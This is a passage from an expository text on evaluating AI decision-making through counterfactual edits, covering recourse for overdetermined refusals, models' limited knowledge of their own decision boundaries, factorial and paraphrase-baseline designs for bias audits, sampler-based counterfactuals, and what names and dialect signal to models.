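The rules alone are therefore enough to predict when removing one correct reason will not reverse a refusal. Arunkumar V rebuilt seven rule systems as small programs. Two control access to documents and to a code repository, two control which software may start on a computing cluster, and three decide eligibility for American food assistance, public housing and federal student aid. In six of the seven, 95 to 100 percent of the refusals with two or more reasons could not be reversed by removing any single correct reason. The exception was the code repository, where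 the reasons share a fact about the user's role and removing any one of them was enough.

Of the 3,108 refusals of food assistance, 2,176 have more than one reason. Some facts, such as age or citizenship, are beyond an applicant's control. In the three benefit systems, applicants could do nothing to reverse 45 to 86 percent of the refusals that have several reasons. These figures count each possible combination of facts once, so they do not describe real applicants.

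Arunkumar V then collected 141,750 explanations from 20 language models, which explained up to 420 refusals under several instructions. Another language model listed the facts each explanation cited, and a program checked whether changing them could lead to approval. On a sample of 200 explanations, a human reader's list of facts led to the same verdict 95 percent of the time.

When a refusal had several reasons, checking whether an explanation was correct revealed almost nothing about whether it gave recourse. One check tested whether the explanation named a reason that the rules had applied. It was scored on how well it separated explanations that gave recourse from those that did not, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The check scored 0.93 for small open models on refusals with one reason, but 0.49 across all 20 models on refusals with several. Language models that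 judged whether the stated reasons were correct scored only 0.56 to 0.62, and they gave 84 to 89 percent of the explanations one of the top two marks out of five.

Some judges did much better when asked instead whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 on this question and a larger Gemma model scored 0.92, but a third judge scored only 0.67.

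The models' own success fell as the number of reasons rose. The table gives the average share of explanations that were recourse-valid:

| Number of reasons | Small open models | Small open models, asked for every rule | Four open models with reasoning | Five frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

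When four open models reasoned through the problem in text before answering, their success rates on refusals that could have several reasons rose from between 40 and 77 percent to between 89 and 99 percent. All 14 open models that had started below 90 percent improved by 14 to 61 percentage points with one added sentence instructing them to name every rule that caused the refusal. Two models that combined reasoning with this instruction reached 97 and 98 percent overall, and 84 to 90 percent when there were four or more reasons. The drawback was longer explanations, which for most small models also included more irrelevant facts. Asking what the person should change, instead of why the request failed, made little difference in the three models tested.

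Recourse validity is a lenient standard. An explanation meets it if some change to the cited facts would get the request approved, even if the explanation recommends a different change. When Arunkumar V asked the same three models exactly what should change and then made those changes, only 17 to 21 percent of the requests passed the rules.

In all of these cases an exact program made the decision and the language models only explained it. The models' scores therefore measure how well they read a policy, not how well they know their own decisions. The hitting-set result holds for any fixed procedure that turns facts into a yes or a no, so it also applies when a language model makes the decision, provided the model always gives the same answer to the same file. But an evaluator can't list a language model's reasons by reading a rulebook and has to look for them by experiment.

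The share of refusals that are overdetermined, meaning that several reasons would each suffice, does not generalize from one agent to another. An agent that strictly follows a written policy will produce such refusals wherever the policy's grounds for refusal overlap. An agent that weighs strengths against weaknesses may let a high income make up for a short credit history, so neither fact alone decides the application.

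### Asking the model what would have changed its decision

If a model could report which edit would have changed its answer, there would be much less searching to do. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on three simple prediction tasks. In one, the model predicted whether a house cost more than $1.5 million from its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The researchers collected each model's predictions for all 1,600 possible houses, so they knew exactly where its answer changed. They then asked the model to alter each house so that the prediction would flip, and tested the altered house in a new conversation.

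The alterations usually worked, but they were far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, yet to get a house above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house available in 46 percent of cases, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of every kind of room. That is as uninformative as telling a refused borrower that a salary of ten million dollars would have been enough. Across all tasks, the models found the smallest sufficient change in about 3 percent of cases.

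When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest possible change, the models changed too little. In an income-prediction task, the share of changes that worked fell from 97 to 36 percent. Given this instruction, the models found the smallest working change in about 15 percent of cases across the three tasks.

The researchers looked for the cause of these failures. They checked one model for unstable predictions and found that 91 percent of its failed alterations still failed under all 50 rewordings of the task, so instability did not explain its failures. Arithmetic did not seem to be the cause either, since o3 could always identify the most similar of four houses. They also read 30 samples of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 70B, an open model. In these samples it never tried to predict its own answer, and it often reasoned about some other model's answers instead. Telling it to predict its own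 answers raised its success only from 21 to 23 percent.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They asked ten open models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the model's own classification would change. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Most edits stayed close to the original text, although the study did not establish the smallest edit that would have worked. When the prompt made a model identify the key words before editing, its edits were smaller and more closely matched the words that human annotators had marked, but they worked no more reliably and often less so. An explanation can therefore look better to a human reader while describing the model less accurately.

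Ordinary explanations also carry some information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) had five language models predict how another model would answer a slightly different case, with and without that model's explanation of its first answer. Across 18 models, the explanations removed 11 to 37 percent of the prediction errors, but 5 to 15 percent of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve.

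Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were more useful than those of other models that had given the same answer, which they take as a sign of self-knowledge. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such advantage when they trained two small models to predict whether a given prompt edit would change a model's behaviour. Training improved the predictions considerably, but afterwards each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Both results can be right, since small models trained to answer yes or no may differ from large ones that explain themselves freely.

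Who is right matters little to an evaluator who can query the model because, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, anyone with this access can run the edit. The model's explanation is still useful as a list of edits to try, as long as the evaluator also tries edits that it doesn't suggest. In the adviser task, Pawar and colleagues also asked the models to name the three facts that had influenced them most. In about 58 percent of cases, a fact that the model left out scored higher than at least one that it named, on the necessity test and on the sufficiency test alike.

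A search can also propose several edits at a time. In *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse Under Fixed LLM Budgets* (Tabei, 2026), a language model suggests changes to a refused application and the decision system checks each suggestion. With the same number of calls to the language model, suggesting up to three changes at once produced more distinct ways to be accepted than suggesting one at a time. However, the solutions found through single changes altered fewer facts, which matters if the purpose is to advise applicants.

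### Editing facts in combination

A factorial design runs every combination of the values that the evaluator has chosen. The four housing applications are the smallest possible example. Let 1 stand for approval and 0 for refusal, and write y₀₀ for the result with both barriers in place, y₁₀ with only the asset barrier removed, y₀₁ with only the home barrier removed and y₁₁ with both removed. The interaction is the part of the joint effect that the two separate effects do not explain:

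interaction = (y₁₁ − y₀₀) − (y₁₀ − y₀₀) − (y₀₁ − y₀₀) = y₁₁ − y₁₀ − y₀₁ + y₀₀

For the family this is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the entire effect is an interaction. The design also gives the average effect of each fact. Removing the asset barrier changes nothing while the family owns the home but changes the decision once it does not, so its average effect is 0.5. A probe that edits the original application one fact at a time would measure only the zero effect.

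In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) used a factorial design to study how Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rates freelancers. The model is in use at Malt, the European freelance marketplace where the researchers work. They generated 10,800 software developer profiles by combining different skills, years of experience, daily rates, platform reputations, names and other attributes. They paired each profile with 16 project descriptions and asked the model to rate the probability of hiring on a ten-point scale, three times for each of the 172,800 pairs.

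In real profiles, experience and reputation tend to go together, so their effects are hard to separate. In the test profiles, every value of one attribute appears equally often with every value of the others, so a simple regression gives the average effect of each. Compared with an ideal candidate's profile, too little experience lowered the score by 2.25 points, no reputation on the platform by 1.2 and quite different skills by 0.7. Women's names and Arabic men's names had no significant average effect. Added together, the separate effects accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the scores.

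The interactions showed that the names had smaller effects. If a profile matched the project in every respect, an Arabic man's name lowered the score by 0.026 points compared with a European man's. Too little experience lowered the score by 0.071 points less with the Arabic name, while having no reputation lowered it by 0.068 points more. Swapping the names on one profile could therefore show an advantage or a disadvantage, depending on the profile. These differences are very small on a ten-point scale and come from one model working in French.

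Even when a score mostly adds up separate effects, applying a cut-off to it can produce overdetermined decisions. Suppose the marketplace recommended only freelancers who scored within one point of the ideal candidate. Someone with too little experience and no reputation would fall about 3.45 points short of the ideal. Correcting only the experience would leave a gap of 1.2 points, and correcting only the reputation would leave 2.25. Neither edit would change the recommendation, though each would clearly change the score. The score is less revealing when an agent applies strict rules, because one remaining barrier may keep it at the bottom of the scale.

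Factorial designs include combinations that rarely occur in practice, and their averages give these as much weight as common ones. Hoffmann and colleagues accepted this to separate the effects. Mayne, Kang and colleagues object to tests that vary one concept at a time, since models may respond to combinations, but they also object to artificial edits that produce implausible cases. They used pairs of existing records that differed in no more than two facts. These pairs are realistic, but the evaluator can test only combinations that appear in the data.

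The larger obstacle is the number of versions. A full factorial design tests every combination of facts, so k facts that each take two values require 2ᵏ versions. Ten facts require 1,024 versions, and the 18 facts in Pawar and colleagues' client files would require 262,144 for a single client, before repeated runs. A fact with five possible values multiplies the total by five instead of two.

Fractional factorial designs reduce this number by running only a chosen subset of the combinations. Suppose an evaluator wants to test assets, home ownership and income, and marks each as +1 if it is acceptable and −1 if it is a barrier. Of the eight combinations, the evaluator might run just the four in which the three marks multiply to +1. In those four, the mark for income always equals the product of the marks for assets and home, so the evaluator cannot distinguish the effect of income from the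 interaction between assets and home, which is what reveals overdetermination.

Larger fractions avoid this confusion. For ten facts, a standard design with 128 versions lets the evaluator estimate each fact's effect and each two-fact interaction separately, provided that interactions among three or more facts are negligible. This condition fails when a refusal has many independent reasons. If four facts are each enough to bar approval, only one of the 16 combinations leads to approval, the one in which all four are acceptable. A half-size design may omit that combination, and the evaluator would then see only refusals.

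When the evaluator already suspects certain facts of being barriers, working from both ends takes fewer versions of the file than testing every combination. The evaluator corrects one fact at a time in the original file, then starts from a file with every suspected barrier corrected and puts them back one at a time. For ten facts, this takes 22 versions instead of 1,024. It can miss a reason that consists of two facts together, such as a low income combined with a high debt, if the file also contains another reason for refusal. Where such a pair is plausible, the evaluator can put both facts back into the corrected file at once, which adds one version.

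## Separating the effect of an edit from sensitivity to any rewording

An evaluator can change a fact in a file only by changing words, and a language model may react to the words as well as to the fact. *Compared to What?* swapped every gendered term in 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender had no bearing on the diagnosis, and a small open model changed 14.9 percent of its answers. When the researchers instead left the gender alone and reworded one sentence of each question, the model changed 14.1 percent of its answers. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, so the first figure is not good evidence that the model diagnoses men and women differently.

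### Why an edit changes more than the attribute

In the study of causation, an edit like the gender swap is a compound treatment, because it changes both the attribute and the wording. An evaluator could make a male patient female, for example, by changing "male" to "female" in the first line, every "he" to "she", or "Mr" to "Mrs", which also implies that the patient is or was married. These edits all produce the same gender but change different words in different places.

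Let Y(g, w) be the model's output when the patient has gender g and the text expresses it with wording w. "The effect of gender" has a single value only if

Y(g, w) = Y(g, w′)

for all wordings w and w′ of the same gender. The name for this assumption is treatment variation irrelevance. If it fails, two evaluators can test the same model for the same attribute and get different results without either having made a mistake.

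The evaluator needs this assumption to conclude that the decision depends on what the edited words stand for, such as the applicant's gender. Without it, the evaluator can still conclude that the decision depends on the words themselves if, for example, changing "he" to "she" lowers the approval rate.

With names, the effect of identity is especially hard to separate from the effect of wording. Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, edited professional profiles and measured how a search model scored them for queries such as "Who is an experienced doctor?" Swapping one person's name for another changed the score by 11 percent on average. Replacing the name with an invented string of letters changed it by 14 percent, and changing a number changed it by only 1.5 percent. Neither control settles whether the model reacts to identity, because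 changing a number is a much milder edit than changing a name, and an invented string removes a recognisable name altogether. Kong also found that a name's spelling predicted part of its effect about as well as the race and gender associated with it. This doesn't show that spelling was the cause, because names common in one group tend to be spelled alike.

A study can limit its claim to a single edit, such as replacing "male" with "female" in the first line, which makes the result precise but narrow. It can also try many wordings and show that the effect stays the same. *Compared to What?* instead measures how much rewording alone changes the output, then checks whether the targeted edit changes it more.

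### The matched paraphrase

Their test has four steps:

1. Make the targeted edit and work out what share of the text's tokens it changes. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads.)
2. Have another language model paraphrase the original text, keeping its meaning and changing about the same share of tokens.
3. Run the model under test on the original, the edited text and the paraphrase.
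4. For each case, measure how far the edit and the paraphrase each moved the output, and test whether the edit moved it further on average.

In one case, a 28-year-old woman asks why her arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. The gender swap changes one of the 58 tokens in her message. The matching paraphrase also changes one, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" in her description of how intense the ache is.

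The edit and the paraphrase it is compared with should change similar amounts of text, because models react more to heavier rewording. When the share of tokens changed by a harmless paraphrase rose from 5 to 60 percent, the flip rate on one medical question rose from 6 to 14 percent. Comparing a light edit with a heavy paraphrase would therefore understate the edit's effect, and the reverse mismatch would overstate it.

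The test in the last step is a paired test. For case i, with original prompt p, edited prompt p′ and paraphrase p″, it uses the difference

Δᵢ = d(pᵢ, pᵢ′) − d(pᵢ, pᵢ″)

where d is the distance between the model's outputs for two prompts. Comparing each case with itself means that a borderline patient, whose result almost any change would alter, does not count as evidence about gender. The researchers conclude that the targeted edit has an effect of its own only if the average Δ is further above zero than chance would explain.

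### Measuring how far the output moved

Suppose an agent's probability of approving a loan falls from 0.95 to 0.85 when the evaluator changes the applicant's name. If the evaluator records only the more likely answer, it records an approval both times and the flip rate is zero. But if the lender acts on sampled answers, the agent refuses 15 such applicants in 100 instead of 5.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence registers this change because it compares the probabilities themselves. For two sets of probabilities P and Q, with M halfway between them, it is

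JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where KL(P, M) = Σ P(k) log₂[P(k) / M(k)]

and the sum runs over the possible answers k. The result is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. In the loan example, M is 0.90 for approval and 0.10 for refusal. The two KL terms are about 0.024 and 0.018, so the divergence is 0.021.

It would also be 0.021 if the probability had risen from 0.85 to 0.95, so the divergence cannot show whom the edit helps. For that, the researchers use log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)], and keep the sign. The log-odds of approval fall from 2.94 to 1.73, a shift of −1.21. They then fit a regression across all cases:

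log-odds after the swap − log-odds after the paraphrase = β × dᵢ + error

dᵢ is +1 if the swap made the person female and −1 if it made the person male. The coefficient β is the average shift toward approval from being described as a woman. If half the files shift by −1.21 and half by +1.21 when their subjects are changed to women, every file has the same divergence as before, but β is zero.

In simulations, the divergence detected moderate effects far more often than the flip rate did. The flip rate does worst when a model nearly always gives the same answer. On one of the medical questions below, the smaller model answered yes in 99 of 100 cases, so there were almost no flips to count.

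### What was left after the comparison

MedPerturb is a set of medical cases whose creators had reported that changes in gender and writing style affected language models' decisions more than those of human experts. *Compared to What?* tested two open Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 100 of the cases. The models answered three yes-or-no questions about each patient, such as whether the patient could manage at home. Four kinds of edit, three questions, five measures and two models made 120 tests, of which five were significant after correction for the number of tests. All five were for the smaller model and an edit that made the patient's language more colourful, with exclamations and words such as "really". None of the 60 tests of gender edits was significant.

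They also tried a weaker comparison, running the unchanged prompt several times to measure how much the answers varied by chance. The effect of the edit exceeded this variation in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, including the gender swap on two questions for the larger model. But in 12 of those 14, the effect did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. Some of this gap may come from differences between the two statistical tests. Even so, rerunning only the original prompt controls for chance but not for sensitivity to wording.

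DiscrimEval contains decision scenarios in which the person's stated age, race and gender vary. The researchers used 70 of them and compared 14 descriptions of the person with a baseline description, a 60-year-old white man. On the larger Llama model, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of a yes by 1.00 on average, enough to raise a probability from 50 to 73 percent. When the effects were compared with that of the matched paraphrase, none of the 14 was significant on either model. The benchmark's creators had reported discrimination in a different model, Claude 2.0, so this result does not overturn their finding.

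The reanalysis of Q-Pain, a set of cases about pain treatment, is less convincing. GPT-2 Large, the old model from the original study, gave significantly different results in 5 of 28 comparisons between racial and gender groups. In four of the five, a matched paraphrase also had a significant effect. This shows the model is sensitive to rewording, but the group effect could still differ from the paraphrase effect in size or direction. A separate regression compared the two effects directly for Black and white men and for Asian and white men, and found no racial effect beyond that of paraphrasing.

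The method does find effects in other data. The researchers gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Changing a biography's subject to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit on both models, and the result held in a separate set of 1,724 biographies. The flip rate was less than one percentage point above the paraphrase baseline, so an evaluator who looked only at flips might have called the models unbiased. The effect was also small compared with the usual 15 to 20 unit spread of the models' log-odds.

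The researchers tested the method with two controls. For the positive control, they swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The two Llama models changed their answers in 87 and 96 percent of cases, far above the paraphrase baseline. For the negative control, they made the patient one year older and asked the same question. The smaller model showed no effect on four of the five measures and a borderline effect on the fifth. The larger model showed little effect on any measure. The positive control is an easy test, though, because no one would expect a method to miss an effect that large.

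### How much a null result proves

A null result here means the edit's effect can't be distinguished from the paraphrase's. A test on 100 cases can miss a considerable effect. If the edit and the paraphrase each flip about one decision in ten, independently of each other, the difference between their flip rates has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. At the strict threshold used for MedPerturb, the flip rate for a gender swap would have to exceed the paraphrase's by about 11 percentage points to count as significant. The divergence is more sensitive, but it also needs enough cases. On the 919 medical exam questions, the larger model changed 7.4 percent of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0 percent after the paraphrase, and this difference was significant at the 5 percent level.

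Paraphrases can also change the meaning. In a medical file, a slightly different word may make a symptom sound more serious or a patient less reliable. The model's output should then change, but that change raises the baseline, so a real effect of gender has to be larger to exceed it.

Many commercial providers do not reveal the probabilities needed to calculate the divergence. An evaluator can estimate them from repeated runs, but would need about 140 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 0.95 to 0.85 on a single file, at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the aim is to estimate an average across files, spreading the runs over many files reduces the number needed.

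All the models in these reanalyses are open, and most are small or old. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested 11 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on invented cases in ten fields, among them hiring, lending and healthcare. Swapping names and other demographic details changed 2.2 percent of decisions on average. Changing only the punctuation, or replacing a single word with a synonym, changed about 5 percent.

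That is reassuring about large effects but not small ones. Each model was tested on only ten demographic swaps per field, so a model that reacted to the name in one hiring decision in twenty would have shown no flips 60 percent of the time. Using a single baseline for every model is also crude. Opus 4.6 changed only 1.3 percent of its decisions across all the kinds of edit in the study, so its random variation is probably well below 5 percent. A demographic flip rate of 4 percent would be concerning in a model that stable.

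Basu and Chakraborty also reframed the facts in cases without changing them, for example by replacing "95% of patients survived" with the statement that 5 percent died. Such changes flipped 20 percent of the answers in investment decisions. By a strict definition, these edits are paraphrases. An evaluator who used them as the baseline would dismiss almost any demographic effect as noise, so a report on a probe needs to include examples of its rewordings.

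### Small effects with a consistent direction

An agent may react to an applicant's name no more strongly than to a reworded sentence and still refuse someone a loan they would have got under another name. A synonym in the covering letter might also have led to a refusal, but that makes the agent unreliable without making the name irrelevant.

The comparison helps in choosing a remedy. If the agent reacts to all rewording without favouring one group, hiding the names will not make its decisions much more dependable. The lender needs a more stable agent, or needs to average several runs per application. If the agent consistently marks down one group's names, averaging will leave the disadvantage in place and make it more consistent.

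The flip rate can't distinguish these situations. Imagine 1,000 applicants:

| | Approvals that become refusals | Refusals that become approvals | Flip rate | Change in approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 50 | 50 | 10% | 0 |
| Names from another group | 80 | 20 | 10% | −60 |

A test that compares only the size of the two effects finds no difference, although the group receives 60 fewer loans when the names are changed. The direction of an effect matters even more when many lenders use the same model. Someone who applies to twenty of them will probably gain from chance wording in some applications and lose in others, but a penalty attached to their name will apply every time.

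This weakens the DiscrimEval result as evidence against discrimination. The researchers tested whether the demographic edits moved the outputs further than paraphrases did, but not whether the edits moved the outputs consistently in one direction. All four racial descriptions and both gender descriptions raised the average log-odds of a yes on both models. These six comparisons share a reference person, so they are not independent, but the pattern is a good reason to run a directional test.

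Such a test still needs the paraphrase baseline, because the shifts caused by paraphrasing do not always average to zero. In the Q-Pain data, the average probability of refusing treatment shifted significantly in all 28 paraphrase comparisons, before correction for the number of tests. An evaluator should therefore compare the average signed shift after the edit with the average signed shift after the paraphrase, as the regression on the biographies does. A measure of the shifts' size, regardless of direction, is also useful because opposite shifts cancel in an average.

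### What would have happened in a single case

Averages don't show whether a particular applicant would have been approved under another name. If the agent always gives the same answer to the same file, the evaluator can find out by changing the name and running the agent once. If the answers vary from run to run, the result depends on how the evaluator treats the randomness. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and a separate step, the sampler, uses random numbers to pick one. For the edited file, the evaluator could draw new random numbers or reuse the ones from the original decision.

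Beckers, in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, defends the new draws. On this view, an ordinary run on the edited prompt is a legitimate sample of what might have happened:

P(output would have been y* if the prompt had been x*, given that prompt x produced y) = P(output is y* when the prompt is x*)

The original output y no longer appears on the right-hand side. Beckers treats the sampling as truly random, and every output token depends on the whole prompt, so the original output carries no information about the probabilities under a different prompt.

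The sampler in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. To find out what the model would have chosen after an edit, it reuses the same random numbers instead of drawing new ones, and changes only the probabilities. Suppose the model chose A when A had a probability of 0.6 and B had 0.4. If the edit changes these to 0.7 and 0.3, the model will choose A again, because A has become more likely and B less likely. With new random numbers, it would choose B 30 percent of the time.

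For the loan applicant whose chance of approval falls from 0.95 to 0.85, and an agent that answers with a single token, the two methods give these results:

| Original decision → decision after the edit | New draws | Reused draws |
|---|---|---|
| Approved → approved | 80.75% | 85% |
| Approved → refused | 14.25% | 10% |
| Refused → approved | 4.25% | 0% |
| Refused → refused | 0.75% | 5% |

Approvals fall by ten percentage points whether each pair of runs uses new random draws or reuses the same ones. The flip rate is 18.5 percent with new draws and 10 percent with reused ones, so flip rates from the two methods are not comparable. Reusing the draws removes the flips that cancel each other, so an evaluator can estimate the ten-point fall to the same precision with about half as many pairs of runs. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled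 Token Generation*, found savings of up to 75 percent when they used shared draws to compare the accuracy of different models. Reusing draws saves runs only if the outputs are positively correlated, which is likely when two prompts are nearly the same.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, extend the idea to text whose random draws nobody saved. They sample draws that could have produced the text, then replay them in a changed model to study the effects of the change. After an edit meant to make the model place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris, the replayed sentences often also changed in unrelated ways.

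Ravfogel and colleagues point out that a counterfactual answer about a single case depends on how the sampler works, which the output probabilities do not reveal. For example, an agent might approve an application half the time under either of two names. One sampler might approve both versions whenever its random number is below 0.5, while another might approve the first name below 0.5 and the second name above it. If the random number is held fixed, changing the name never changes the decision under the first sampler and always changes it under the second. An evaluator who sees only approval rates cannot distinguish the two samplers. The same problem arose for recourse, where two causal models agreed on every experiment but disagreed about the individual.

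Beckers sees this dependence as a reason not to define counterfactuals by the draws. If a system took its random numbers from the time of day, what it would have done with another prompt could differ between Tuesday and Wednesday, although the day has nothing to do with the applicant. Beckers regards reusing the draws as adding a preference for outputs similar to the original. Reuse is useful for comparing models with fewer runs, but it hinders a search for counterfactual explanations, which looks for small edits that produce very different outputs.

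Chatzi and colleagues accept that their choice of sampler is an assumption and that similarity to the original is not always appropriate. The dispute matters less for an audit, since both methods give the same difference in approval rates. New draws are the practical choice with black-box access, where the evaluator can't control the sampler. The evaluator can then give the applicant only a probability, such as an 85 percent chance of approval under the other name.

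Reused draws are more useful to an evaluator who runs an open model and wants to see how one change spreads through a longer output. Chatzi and colleagues had a small Llama model write 114 fictional census records, in which men and women had the same median income. They then changed the sex in each record and let the model rewrite the rest with the same draws. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they became men, a pattern that the equal medians had hidden. The result describes the model's associations with sex and doesn't measure the effect of sex on real incomes.

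Neither method replaces the paraphrase baseline, because a model can be sensitive to wording even when the randomness in sampling is held fixed. In another of Chatzi and colleagues' examples, the model wrote a story about a sea captain named Lyra, who gives up everything for riches and loses the love of her crew and family. When the researchers changed her name to Maeve and reused the same random draws, the opening stayed almost the same, but Maeve was reunited with the sailor she loved.

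## What a demographic cue stands for

Suppose an agent approves fewer loans when an evaluator changes applicants' names from Emily to Lakisha, and the drop is larger and more consistent than rewording would produce. The evaluator can report that the name changed the decisions. But people and models infer more than race from names, so the evaluator must also show that the agent was reacting to race before reporting that race changed the decisions.

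### What else a name signals

Morla and colleagues tested what four models infer from the benchmark's names. All four identified the intended race every time. But one model also assigned lower social status to 93 percent of the names meant to sound Black, while another assigned it to none of them. Human raters did so for 56 percent. Some of the models also rated these names as less familiar than the rest. Swapping the names therefore changes race, status and familiarity together, and an agent that marks an applicant down could be reacting to any of them.

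Names also suggest age. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models choose between two first names to fill the blank in a sentence. Across 300,000 responses, gender influenced the choice most, followed by age, popularity and race. The models weren't making a decision about anyone, so the order might differ in hiring or lending. A name may also suggest that an applicant comes from abroad, which a lender's agent might connect with a short credit history.

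Models can infer ethnicity from names fairly well. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) reports up to 84.7 percent accuracy on American voters who had stated their own race. But an evaluator can't assume that every model associates names with ethnicity as people do. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) checked models' impressions of 80 names against human ratings. One model's ratings of ethnic background had a correlation of −0.71 with the human ones.

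Which applicants an agent disadvantages depends on whether it reacts to the class or the race that a name suggests. An agent that penalises names that sound poor will also penalise white applicants with such names and spare some Black applicants, while one that penalises names that sound Black will do so whatever class they suggest. To distinguish the two, an evaluator needs names of both races with the same perceived class. Morla and colleagues call that a different experiment from theirs.

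### From association to decision

A model may associate a name with high or low status without acting on it. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this with Chilean surnames, some of which are closely tied to Santiago's elite. To measure association, the study had eight models divide 100 points among the kinds of school or university that someone with a given surname might have attended. To measure decisions, it had them score applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, varying the surname while keeping the evidence the same.

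The models gave elite surnames between 6 and 62 more points than common surnames in the high-status categories. They also gave elite surnames more points than rare surnames with no elite association, so rarity alone does not explain the difference. However, five of the eight models scored applicants with elite and common surnames within a tenth of a standard deviation of each other, and the other three showed no consistent preference for elite surnames. Gemini 3.6 Flash associated elite surnames with high status most strongly, but its decisions were almost the same for applicants with elite and common surnames.

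Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and its effect on decisions was only 0.2. With so few models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong relationship is still possible. The main test also gave the models four relevant facts about each applicant and told them how to weigh them, which left less room for impressions than a vague application would. Asking a model what a name suggests can therefore reveal what swapping names might change, but not which of those changes affected the decision.

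One model, Qwen 3.7 Max, gave lower scores whenever a surname appeared, by about 3 points for elite and common names and 6 for rare ones. An evaluator who compared named applications only with anonymous ones could easily have mistaken this drop for a reaction to status.

### Names, dialects and labels

A name is only one way to signal a group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using requests for advice about health, salaries and the law. They gave the user's first name, stated the user's race and gender, or put an earlier conversation with someone from the group before the question. For race, they also translated questions into African American Vernacular English, a dialect associated with Black Americans, so that "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained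 weight loss".

The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender. Combining about 14,400 questions with hundreds of names, labels and conversations produced 14.8 million prompts. The researchers tested GPT-5.2 and two small open models, and measured how far each cue shifted the answer to each question from the answer without a cue. They then checked whether different cues produced the same pattern of shifts:

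| Shifts compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same race, names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Same race, conversations from different collections | 0.92 |
| Same race, names and stated labels | 0.84 |
| Same race, conversations and other kinds of cue | 0.7 |
| Same race, dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |
| Black and White users, same cue | 0.98 |

Changing the kind of cue altered the pattern of answers more than changing the race did, but the models may still have treated the races differently. If a model recommended exactly $1,000 less to Black users on every salary question, the two sets of shifts would still correlate perfectly.

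Comparing average outcomes can detect such a gap, but here the conclusion often depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues pointed in opposite directions about which race the model favoured, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true for gender. A single cue gave a different direction from the majority of cues in 32 percent of cases for race and 23 percent for gender. These are not quite error rates, since the majority could be wrong. Outcomes for Black and White users were usually almost the same when the cue was a name, but often differed when it was dialect or a stated label.

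One reason is that models often fail to pick up the cue. The researchers asked the models to infer the user's race from the same prompts, with "Unknown" as a possible answer. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99 percent of the time from a stated label, but only 9 to 36 percent of the time from names and less than 2 percent from earlier conversations. The models Morla and colleagues tested recognised race perfectly, perhaps because the question was about the name itself, whereas in Tonneau and colleagues' prompts the name stood above an unrelated request. If a name swap has no effect, then, the model may have ignored race or never inferred it. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), another study of name swaps, lists this among its limitations.

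But a cue can matter even if the model infers nothing about race. OLMo2-7B, one of the open models, never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect shifted its average outcomes by 4 to 8 percent, more than for either of the other models. Translation into dialect also changes a question's grammar and reading level, and reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations. The model may have been reacting to the phrasing, so a dialect test needs a paraphrase baseline too. Race may also have influenced the advice in a way that the model's answer about the user's race did not reveal.

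### Résumés without names

Employers can hide names from a screening agent, but other demographic cues remain. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, generated a nameless résumé for each of 100 job advertisements in Singapore. They added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that people there associate with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. For example, a Malay applicant might volunteer at a mosque, and an Indian woman might list classical dance. They made five versions of each résumé for each of the eight groups, which gave them 4,100 résumés including the originals.

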